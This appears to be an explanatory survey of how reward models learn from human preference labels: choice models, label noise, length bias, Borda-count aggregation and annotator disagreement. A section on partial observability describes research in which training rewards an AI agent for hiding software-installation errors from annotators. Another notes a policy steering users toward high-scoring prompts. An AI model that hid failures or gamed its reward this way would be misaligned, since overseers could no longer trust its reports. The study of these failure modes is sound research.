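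A regression model predicts the average rating, so an answer that everyone rates 5 gets the same score as one that half rate 1 and half rate 9. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that instead outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. It needs no extra layer. After the language model reads the prompt and the answer, the method takes the probabilities it assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as the next word and rescales them to sum to one.

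The method can learn from ordinary comparisons. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the predicted distributions for the winner and the loser, the probability that the winner gets the higher rating is

$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{9}p_w(i)\sum_{j<i}p_l(j),$$

and the loss is $-\log P$. Suppose the winner has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the loser has equal chances of a 5 and a 4. The winner is certain to come out ahead with a 7, and does so half the time with a 5, so $P=0.6+0.4\times0.5=0.8$. The remaining 20% is a tie, which the loss counts as a failure.

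Rating distributions can represent preferences that single scores cannot. Suppose answer A gets a 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B gets a 1, 6 or 8, and C gets a 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce this cycle. But the method loses this advantage when it reduces each distribution to a single number for the policy, because it uses the average rating, which is 5 for all three answers.

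Comparisons alone don't tie the ratings to a fixed standard, because the loss depends only on which rating is higher. Ratings of 9 and 8 fit a pair as well as 3 and 2. Any absolute meaning has to come from what the language model already associates with the digits. To set a standard, the paper labels answers "bad", "normal" or "good" and trains the model to rate them mostly in the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, respectively. Training can still use pairs without these labels. In a test on 100 good and 100 bad answers selected by experts, the labels moved most of the ratings into the right range.

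The improvement in ranking is modest. With the same 32-billion-parameter base model, switching from the distribution to the pairwise loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1% across benchmarks. On a test of role-playing answers, the overall score, which combines pairwise accuracy with measures of how well the model picks out the best and worst answers, was as follows:

| Loss | Role-play data only | With general data added |
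|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 63.5% | 66.3% |
| Margin | 64.2% | 67.9% |
| Distribution over ratings | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| Distribution with quality labels | 65.4% | 70.2% |

Without the quality labels, the distribution performs almost the same as the margin loss. Adding the labels, which people had checked carefully, gains one to two points here. On four general benchmarks, adding labels changed average accuracy by −0.3 to +0.7 points. An AI model had produced most of those labels, and people had corrected them only lightly.

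The paper suggests that a wide distribution can reveal disagreement among annotators, but comparisons often can't show which answer they disagree about. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. The model can fit this by treating A as the controversial answer, with a 70% chance of a 9 and a 30% chance of a 1, and giving B a score of 5 with certainty. It can fit the same data equally well by treating B as the controversial answer, with a 70% chance of a 1 and a 30% chance of a 9, and giving A the certain 5.

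## What does an annotator's choice reveal?

The Bradley-Terry model behind the pairwise loss is one *choice model*, an assumption about how people turn values into choices. A different choice model changes the predicted probability inside the loss, so training on the same labels can produce different scores, or identical scores that mean something different.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

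The choice model matters a great deal when annotators compare sequences of actions, as they did with Christiano and colleagues' video clips. That loss assumes that people tend to prefer the clip that collects more reward. If $R(c)$ is the total reward in clip $c$, then

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big).$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let $V(s)$ be the most reward that an agent can expect to collect from situation $s$ onwards. The *regret* of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_1$ is

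$$\text{regret}(c)=V(s_0)-\big[R(c)+V(s_1)\big],$$

and the choice model becomes

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A)\big).$$

This version applies to tasks where actions have predictable results. If results depend partly on chance, regret depends on the expected value of each action, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

Suppose that every step has a reward of −1 and two vehicles start five steps from their goal. One takes two steps towards it and the other takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the reward model predicts a 50–50 split. The first vehicle has a regret of 0, because it can still reach the goal in five steps total. The second now needs at least nine, so its regret is 4, and the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip. In another of the paper's examples, one car speeds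 towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has a higher reward than the second, but also a higher regret.

Knox and colleagues tested the regret and reward models on people who had learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned \$50, hitting a sheep lost \$50 and an ordinary move cost \$1 or \$2. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out choices was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57% and the reward model 54%. Regret describes these choices better, but neither model predicts them well. When trained on fewer than about 100 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies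 more often than the reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did.

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, a regret-based choice model gives the ordinary pairwise loss. The regret of an answer is the best possible score for that prompt minus the answer's own score, and the best possible score cancels when we compare two answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, also note that training on single steps largely removes the differences between these choice models.

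The difference returns in longer conversations, where an annotator may prefer a clarifying question because of where it will lead, although it answers nothing yet. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine what happens if people judge by regret but developers treat the fitted scores as rewards. The scores then approximate the *optimal advantage*, which is zero for the best action in each situation and negative for every other action. A policy that maximises the sum of exact advantages is still optimal, so the mistake is often harmless. It can do damage when estimation errors put the best score in some situations above zero, because an agent may then collect reward by looping through the same situations. Pairwise training creates a similar risk because it leaves a free constant in the scores for each prompt.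 If developers add up scores over a conversation, the policy can gain by steering the user towards prompts with high constants.

### Judging only what is visible

Annotators who assess an AI agent's work often see a log or a summary instead of everything the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that people then judge by what they believe happened. If $G$ is the true value of the agent's behaviour, and $o$ and $o'$ are what the annotator sees of two attempts, the choice model is

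$$P(o\succ o')=\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid o]-\mathbb{E}[G\mid o']\big),$$

where the averages follow the annotator's beliefs.

Their main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. In a simplified version, a visible failure is worth −4 to the user, a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user won't know to fix it, and not trying is worth 0. Hiding a failure and not trying both leave an empty log. If an annotator considers the two equally likely, they value an empty log at −2.5 and prefer it to an honest log of errors 82% of the time. Training then favours hiding failures. An annotator who thinks an empty log means a hidden failure more than 80% of the time would prefer the honest log.

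Lang and colleagues prove that something like this must happen whenever limited observation leads training to a worse policy. Let $J$ be a policy's average true value and $J_o$ its average value as annotators see it. If $E^+$ is the average amount by which they overestimate it and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it, then

$$J_o=J+E^+-E^-.$$

If the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are each suboptimal by the other's standard, the one that looks best has a higher $J_o$ and a lower $J$, so its $E^+-E^-$ must be higher. Its $E^+$ is therefore higher (which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*), its $E^-$ is lower (*overjustification*), or both. For example, an agent is overjustifying if it gives the user a lot of unwanted detail to prove it did the work. The theorem assumes unlimited data and that the same behaviour always produces the same observations.

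Developers who knew what annotators believe could use this choice model in the loss. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases. The standard method never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so people's choices reveal only an average of the two values, which isn't enough information to find the best policy.

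### Scores as the annotator's own distribution

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, keep the Bradley-Terry formula but interpret it differently. They suppose that an annotator has a probability distribution $p$ over answers and chooses according to

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}.$$

The pairwise loss is then lowest when $r(y)=\log p(y)$ plus a constant, so the preference model has estimated the annotator's distribution.

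This interpretation matters when developers train the policy. If an annotator prefers A to B 80% of the time, $p(A)$ is four times $p(B)$. A policy that copied the distribution would give A four times as often as B. The usual objective with a KL penalty instead gives

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

If an annotator picks A over B four times out of five, the reference policy gives both equally often, and $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy gives A about a million times as often as B, since $4^{10}$ is 1,048,576. That makes sense if the annotator always thinks A is better but sometimes picks B by mistake, but not if the annotator wants variety, and the choices look the same in both cases.

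The formula also tends to favor short texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so long texts have very low probabilities. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated annotator. It preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 about 97% of the time, although it had learned to write only long ones. They therefore propose replacing $p(y)$ with $p(y)^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With this change, the simulated annotator preferred the short sentences only 5% of the time.

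The paper proves that training recovers $p$ for a family of formulas that includes both of these, provided that the loss assumes the rule the annotator actually follows. If it assumes the wrong rule, training can produce a policy that nobody wants. In one simulation, one annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, and the data don't record who made each choice. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee. These experiments confirm the mathematics, but they don't show which rule people follow, because all the annotators are simulated.

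### Loss aversion

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, draws on prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles. In this account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, become less sensitive to further changes as either grows, and mind a loss about twice as much as they enjoy an equal gain.

KTO trains the policy directly and doesn't need pairs, only a label of good or bad for each answer. Let

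$$u=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z\right),$$

where the reference point $z$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. The loss is $\lambda_G\,\sigma(-u)$ for a good answer and $\lambda_B\,\sigma(u)$ for a bad one, up to a constant. Making $\lambda_B$ larger than $\lambda_G$ would represent loss aversion.

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat pairwise methods such as DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. This is good evidence that single labels can be enough, but weak evidence for the psychological theory behind KTO. KTO's standard setting makes the two weights equal, which removes loss aversion. Even if unequal weights worked better, that wouldn't show that annotators are loss-averse, because unequal weights can also compensate for a dataset with many more good labels than bad ones. And the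 theory describes how people feel about outcomes such as money, whereas $u$ measures how far the policy has changed an answer's probability, which annotators don't see.

The shape of KTO's loss could also explain the results. Its slope has magnitude $\lambda\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, which is at most $0.25\lambda$ and falls to about $0.007\lambda$ when $u$ is 5 or −5. A label that strongly contradicts the policy therefore has almost no effect under KTO, while under the pairwise loss it produces the largest gradient. If many of those labels are mistakes, KTO would do well whether or not people are loss-averse. A direct test would measure annotators' loss aversion and check whether the best weights match it.

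### Labels that flip

Some choices are plain mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which is the same as flipping 5% of the labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the probability of a flip vary between pairs, since some pairs are harder to judge. If $p=\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability that the annotator truly prefers the recorded winner and $\varepsilon$ is the probability of a flip, the loss is

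$$L=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)\big].$$

Differentiating gives the force with which a pair widens the score difference:

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}.$$

| Winner's score minus loser's | No flips (pairwise loss) | $\varepsilon=0.05$ | $\varepsilon=0.2$ | $\varepsilon=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.005 |
| −1.5 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.29 | −0.13 |
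| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.29 |

Even a small probability $\varepsilon$ that a label was flipped greatly reduces the label's effect on training if the model assigns that label a very low probability. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the label has no effect, and above that the loss trains the model to score the recorded loser higher.

Xu and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon$ with a logistic regression on features of the pair, such as the answers' average length and the gap between their lengths. They apply the loss to DPO and alternate between updating the policy and the flip model. To test it, they flipped a share of the labels and measured pairwise accuracy on clean pairs:

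| Model trained on UltraFeedback | Labels flipped | DPO | Best other method | Flip-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Pythia 1B | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Pythia 1B | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Llama 8B | 20% | 73.9% | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Llama 8B | 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |

The gains are large, but the simulated mistakes are unusually easy to learn. Xu and colleagues ran a logistic model on the same kinds of features and flipped every label for which the model's output passed a threshold. Real annotators don't make mistakes by a fixed rule. The row without added flips is closer to practice, and there the flip-aware loss raised accuracy by 4.9 points over DPO but left the policy's win rate at 67%. UltraFeedback's labels also come from an AI model, so any mistakes in that row don't come from human fatigue or distraction.

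The paper's guarantees have a similar limit. It proves that training recovers the true preferences if the flip probabilities are right, and that the flip model converges quickly if the true preferences are already known, but in practice the method has to learn both at once. Its initial estimate therefore matters a lot. On another dataset with 20% of labels flipped, an initial period of training for the flip model raised accuracy from 85.0% to 98.6%.

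### Length and style

Random mistakes tend to average out over many pairs, but a consistent bias doesn't. In open preference datasets, the longer answer wins 56 to 63% of the time, according to figures from Singhal and colleagues (cited in Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning in Practice*). Longer answers may deserve some of these wins, since they can be more complete.

A mild bias in the labels can become a strong incentive in training. Suppose that an extra 100 words adds 0.4 to the log-odds that people choose an answer, whatever it says. Between two equally good answers, one that is 100 words longer wins 60% of the time. A score equal to quality plus 0.4 per 100 words fits these choices perfectly, so removing the length bonus would not lower the pairwise loss. If the pattern holds for longer texts, a policy that adds 1,000 words gains 4 points, as much as it would from a quality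 improvement that 98% of annotators would prefer.

One response is to give the preference model these features explicitly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) adds an answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it is a refusal to the inputs of the scoring layer. On HH-RLHF, this raised ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate preferred from rejected answers (0.5 is chance), from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But if annotators are biased towards length, a model given the length will predict their biased choices better. Developers could delete the length term before training a policy. That wouldn't fully remove the bias, because the network's representation of the text also contains its length, and it would discard whatever length truly contributes to quality.

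Wang and colleagues keep the pairwise loss but change how much each training pair counts. Their method, *patterning*, comes from a 2026 paper by Wang and Murfet, who had tried it only on small models with synthetic tasks. To apply it to style, the team uses RM-Bench, a benchmark that gives each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer is more elaborate in the Easy split, the styles match in Normal, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in Hard. A model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

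The method starts with an ordinary preference model and samples many slightly different versions of it. For each training pair, it measures whether the versions with a lower loss on that pair also have a lower loss on each split. These covariances form a matrix $\chi$, which estimates how giving a pair more weight would change the benchmark losses. The researchers choose a desired change $d$, here a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Normal and Hard, and give pair $j$ the weight

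$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\,(\chi^{+}d)_j.$$

The pseudo-inverse $\chi^{+}$ finds the smallest change in the weights that would produce $d$ if the effects were additive, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If a weight is negative, the method swaps the winner and the loser and uses the weight's absolute value. The team then trains a new model on the reweighted data. The table shows the average accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model over five runs. It also includes a second version that sets separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt.

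| Test | Ordinary training | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The model relied less on style, but it didn't get better at recognising correct answers when the styles matched. The benchmark also supplied the targets, so the gain on Hard partly reflects what the method was trained to do. RewardBench 2 is a more independent test, though the team consulted it when choosing settings. Accuracy there fell in both versions.

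The method's worst side effect shows how hard it is to tell bias from quality. On safety prompts that a model should answer, Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which annotators had rejected a short refusal in favour of an answer at least twice as long. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27 and reversed the labels of 27% of them, but annotators had good reason to prefer the longer response, since it gave an answer instead of a refusal. Resetting the weights to 1 reduced the fall to 13.3 points and left the gain on Hard intact.

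The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller model and 13.6 points in a larger one from the same family, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model. Computing the weights took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips. A rival method, SteerRM, suppresses formatting features inside a trained model, with reported gains of up to 13.2 points on Hard without retraining. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on their scores.

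### Can choices separate values from errors?

All of these methods divide a choice into what the annotator values and something that distorts it, but the choices alone don't determine that division. Suppose the log-odds of preferring A to B are 1.5. A may be better by 1.5, with length having no effect. It may be better by 0.5, with its extra length adding 1, or worse by 0.5, with its extra length adding 2. In general, if scores $s$ fit the choices, then values $s-b$ combined with a bias $b$ fit them equally well, for any $b$.

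Flips have the same problem. If one answer is recorded as the winner 70% of the time, the true preference for it may be 70% with no flips, or 90% with a flip probability of 25%. Even the direction of the preference is uncertain, because an annotator with the opposite values who always tries to pick the worse answer would make the same choices. More data of the same kind doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed more generally that, without further assumptions, nobody can learn both a person's values and how that person turns values into actions.

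The methods avoid this problem by restricting the form the errors can take. Xu and colleagues, for instance, assume that the chance of a flip depends on a few features, such as length. If people really want different things from long answers than from short ones, the model may treat those preferences as errors and reverse them.

A richer choice model can therefore lead to worse policies, even if it is correct. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which they know exactly what the annotator believes, yet some of the value functions that fit the choices produce worse policies than standard training does. But the pairwise loss isn't neutral either, because using its scores as values assumes that annotators see everything that matters and have no bias towards length. These assumptions are often false.

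Separating annotators' values from their errors requires information beyond their choices. Response times and written reasons may provide some of it. Developers could also have annotators judge a sample of the work with full logs and plenty of time, then compare these choices with the usual ones. Lang and colleagues mention a proposal to mix such expensive judgements with cheap ones. For style, Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Moya and colleagues that a simple model relies less on style when pairs of equally good answers that differ only in style are added to its training data. This method still requires someone to decide that the answers are equally good.

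Developers can try to change how people choose so that their choices fit the choice model, rather than changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this in a driving game with known rewards. Showing participants each clip's reward or regret brought their choices close to the corresponding model, as did training them to judge clips by one of these quantities. Of these two methods, only training would work in practice, since displaying the quantities requires knowing the rewards that developers want to learn. Rewording the question helped in some settings but not in others. When participants had to apply their training to a new task, their choices no longer followed one of the models, possibly because the work was too tiring.

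## What does one score mean when annotators disagree?

Two careful annotators can choose different answers because they want different things. A preference model that isn't given the annotator's identity has to fit both annotators' choices with the same scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or passing mood.

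The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of the users who give feedback come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. A preference model trained on their choices gives lower scores to answers that mention it. Leaving the grant out saves high-income students a few seconds of reading but could keep a low-income student out of college.

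### Borda count

Suppose that developers have unlimited comparisons, draw each pair of answers uniformly at random, and let every answer have its own free score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pairwise loss then ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average chance of beating another answer. The proof starts from the balance between predicted and actual wins:

$$\sum_{c\ne a}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c\ne a}P(a\succ c).$$

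If we add one half to both sides of the equation, for a comparison of $a$ with itself, the left side becomes $f(r_a)$, where $f(t)=\sum_c\sigma(t-r_c)$ is the same function for every answer. Since $f$ always increases, the answer with more wins must have the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the equation to Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose that 80% of people value answer A at 0.4 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 20% value A at 1.0 and B at 0. Everyone always chooses the answer they value more. A has the higher average value, 0.52 against 0.40, but B wins 80% of the comparisons, so its score is $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ higher than A's. The preference model has made no statistical mistake, since it predicts the choices perfectly. It has no way to learn that the minority cares ten times as much. (The averages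 assume that one person's 0.5 is worth the same as another's, which is itself debatable.)

Borda count replaces each person's value for an answer with the answer's rank in that person's ordering, and averages the ranks. This limits the influence of people with extreme values, which hurts the low-income students but could also protect everyone else from a few fanatics.

With three answers, the preference model can also overrule a majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this case:

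| Share of people | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. The Borda counts are 60% for A, 65% for B and 25% for C, so B gets the highest score, even though A has the highest average value and most people prefer it to either alternative.

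The ranking by Borda count matches the ranking by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. This is plausible when the deviations come from slips of attention, but less so when they come from differences in need, which affect some answers far more than others.

No other loss can recover the average value from these choices in general. If half of the people value B at 3 more than A and the other half value it at 1 less, B is better by 1 on average. If half value B at 1 more and the other half at 3 less, B is worse by 1 on average. When everyone chooses the option they value more, both populations split 50–50 between A and B. The problem remains when choices are noisy. If 20% of people prefer A by 5 points, 80% prefer B by 0.5 points, and all of them choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the split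 is again about 50–50, although A is better by 0.6 on average.

Real datasets mostly have one pair of answers per prompt, so they don't meet the theorem's conditions. Even where the theorem holds, the ranking depends on which answers developers compare. Add two paraphrases of A to the three answers above, and suppose people have no preference between A and its paraphrases. A now has an expected 2.2 wins against its four opponents and B has 2.1, so A overtakes B without anyone's preferences changing. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this could easily happen in practice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a fix that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed in 2025. Their method gives each answer a weight equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, and multiplies the loss on each pair by both answers' weights. Paraphrases then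 split one weight between them, though someone still has to choose how to measure closeness.

### Why annotators might misreport

Voting theorists have long known that people can gain by lying under Borda count. In the three-answer case, the 60% who like A best don't get it, because B has the higher score. Suppose some of them falsely report that they prefer C to B, while still reporting honestly that they prefer A to both. Each false report takes a win from B, and once more than 10% of all annotators do this, B's Borda count falls below 60% and A comes first. This works because B's score depends on how often it beats C, which has nothing to do with whether people prefer B to A.

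To do this deliberately, annotators need some idea of how others will choose and which answers developers will compare. A single contractor labelling random pairs knows neither. The risk is greater when a chatbot collects feedback from the public and an organised group wants to change the chatbot's answers on one topic.

Methods designed to protect minorities can also be manipulated. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, trains the policy to do as well as possible for whoever is worst off. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two annotators. The first values A at 0.5 and B at 0.75, and the second values A at 0.5 and B at 0.375. If both report honestly, the method chooses A, because the worse-off annotator then gets 0.5 rather than 0.375. If the first annotator pretends to value A at less than 0.375, the method chooses B, and the first annotator gets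 0.75 instead of 0.5.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. In *distributional preference learning* (DPL), the model outputs a range of possible values for each answer instead of one score. They test two forms. The first outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for a normal distribution, and its loss for a winner $w$ and a loser $l$ is

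$$L=-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_w-\mu_l}{\sqrt{s_w^2+s_l^2}}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ again the cumulative normal curve. The second outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced values. Its loss works like the one for distributions over ratings from 1 to 9, except that a tie counts as half a win.

The model can learn the spread because an answer that divides people loses fairly often to weak answers and wins fairly often against strong ones. In a simulation, everyone agreed on the options' values, which lay between 0 and 0.8, except for a top group that half of the people valued very highly and the other half valued at zero. Ordinary training followed the Borda count and lowered the top group's scores, while DPL gave these options a wide spread.

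The main experiment used HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Originally, a model could often predict the criterion from the prompt, since most of the harmlessness prompts try to provoke bad behaviour. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite criterion. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the resulting data and tested it on 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one.

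| Preference model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, normal, mean value | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, normal, cautious value | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten values, mean value | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
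| DPL, ten values, cautious value | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious value is the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution. A harmful answer that follows the user's instructions scores well on one criterion and very badly on the other, so its distribution is wide and its cautious value is low. All of the improvement comes from using this value, because the mean values did worse than ordinary training. The ten-value form cut failures from 47 to 25. The normal form avoided only nine failures and lost about two points of accuracy on helpfulness. The team had also strengthened the hidden context by relabelling the data, and they didn't train a policy on any of the scores.

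DPL also estimates $r^2$, the fraction of the variation in value that the answers themselves explain. With the normal form, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. With the ten-value form, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the criteria lowered $r^2$ in both forms, as expected. But the two forms gave quite different figures for the same data, so a single $r^2$ doesn't show how much hidden context a dataset has.

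The estimated spread also depends on DPL's assumption that the two answers' values are independent, as if a different person had judged each one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no method that minimises an average loss can reliably estimate how much score differences vary between people. DPL's spread is therefore more useful as a warning that annotators may disagree than as a measurement of how much they do.

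Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep a single score and try to make its predictions match the share of people who prefer each answer. They asked Llama-3 70B to judge each training pair ten times, then used the margin loss with a margin of 1 if the ten judgements agreed and 0 if they split evenly. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 test pairs. The correlation between these estimates and the model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. The gain is small, and the test compares a language model's guesses about other people's opinions with three annotators' guesses.

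### Can comparisons reveal different types of annotator?

When choices between answers A and B split evenly, there are at least three possible explanations. Everyone may be choosing almost at random, half the people may firmly prefer A and half B, or everyone may think the answers are equally good and be choosing only because they have to. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Yet each calls for a different response, such as averaging out the noise, personalising the answers or asking a better question.

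Two changes to data collection would separate them. A "no preference" option identifies people who see no difference. Asking the same person twice identifies firm disagreement, because people with firm views repeat their choices. If $D$ is how often two different people disagree and $D'$ is how often one person disagrees with their own earlier choice, then

$$D-D'=\frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is the variance of people's stable leanings on a scale from −1 (always B) to 1 (always A). For two equal groups with opposite firm views, $D=0.5$, $D'=0$ and $\tau=1$. The formula requires people to judge afresh the second time, whereas an annotator who remembers the first choice will look firmer than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data.

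Learning which preferences go together is harder. Suppose all six rankings of A, B and C are equally common in one population, and a second population is split evenly between A > B > C and C > B > A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so no number of anonymous pairwise comparisons can distinguish them. Asking annotators to pick the best of all three can, because B wins a third of the time in the first population and never in the second.

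Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove this for a model in which people's values for the answers follow a joint normal distribution. Pairwise choices always leave infinitely many possible correlations between the values, whereas best-of-three choices determine them, up to shifts and scaling that don't affect anyone's choice. The reason is that pairs and triples together give the frequency of each full ranking:

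$$P(A\succ B\succ C)=P(B\succ C)-P(B\text{ is best of the three}).$$

In the second population, this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

Pairwise comparisons can identify types of annotator if developers record who made each one, so Raheja and Pochhi's conclusion that this requires rankings of three or more answers is too strong. If everyone in the two populations compared A with B and then B with C, only a sixth of the first population would choose A and then B, compared with half of the second. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports a general result that two comparisons per annotator are enough under mild conditions. Many preference datasets already contain many comparisons per annotator, so keeping an anonymous identifier with each label may be the easiest improvement.

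### Scores for each group or person

Once developers know which labels came from the same person, they can learn several sets of scores. Suppose that there are $K$ types of annotator and type $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the population. If $\Delta_{jk}$ is the winner's score minus the loser's on an annotator's $j$th comparison, according to type $k$'s scores, the loss for that annotator is

$$L=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\prod_j\sigma(\Delta_{jk}).$$

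Training usually alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type and updating each type's scores, giving more weight to annotators who are more likely to belong to that type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of DPO that use this procedure to train a separate policy for each type.

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, and an annotator makes choices that each have a probability of 80% under the first type and 30% under the second. The probability that the annotator belongs to the first type is 73% after one choice and 95% after three. With only one comparison per annotator, the product of choice probabilities has a single factor, so the loss depends only on the average prediction across types, and many different sets of types fit equally well.

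Other methods give every person their own scores. Fitting a separate model for each user would take too much data, so these methods learn a short list of shared scores $f(x,y)$ and a list of weights $w_i$ for each user $i$. The shared scores might represent qualities such as brevity or warmth. The user's score for an answer is $w_i^\top f(x,y)$, and the loss is still the pairwise loss. A few comparisons are enough to set a new user's weights. But these methods can't fit a user well if none of the shared scores match that user's needs, and such users are likely to come from groups that are rare in the training data.

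Halpern and colleagues (2025) fit a small collection of scoring functions without needing to know who the annotators are. They fit the functions so that, if 80% of people prefer response B to response A, functions with 80% of the total weight do too. This keeps minority views in the model. But two different populations that both split 50–50 on every pair would produce the same data, so the individual functions may not correspond to any real group.

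### Unanimity and majority rule

Voting theorists judge a voting rule by whether it satisfies *axioms*, properties that any reasonable rule should arguably have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two axioms to preference models. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the scores put the answers in that order.

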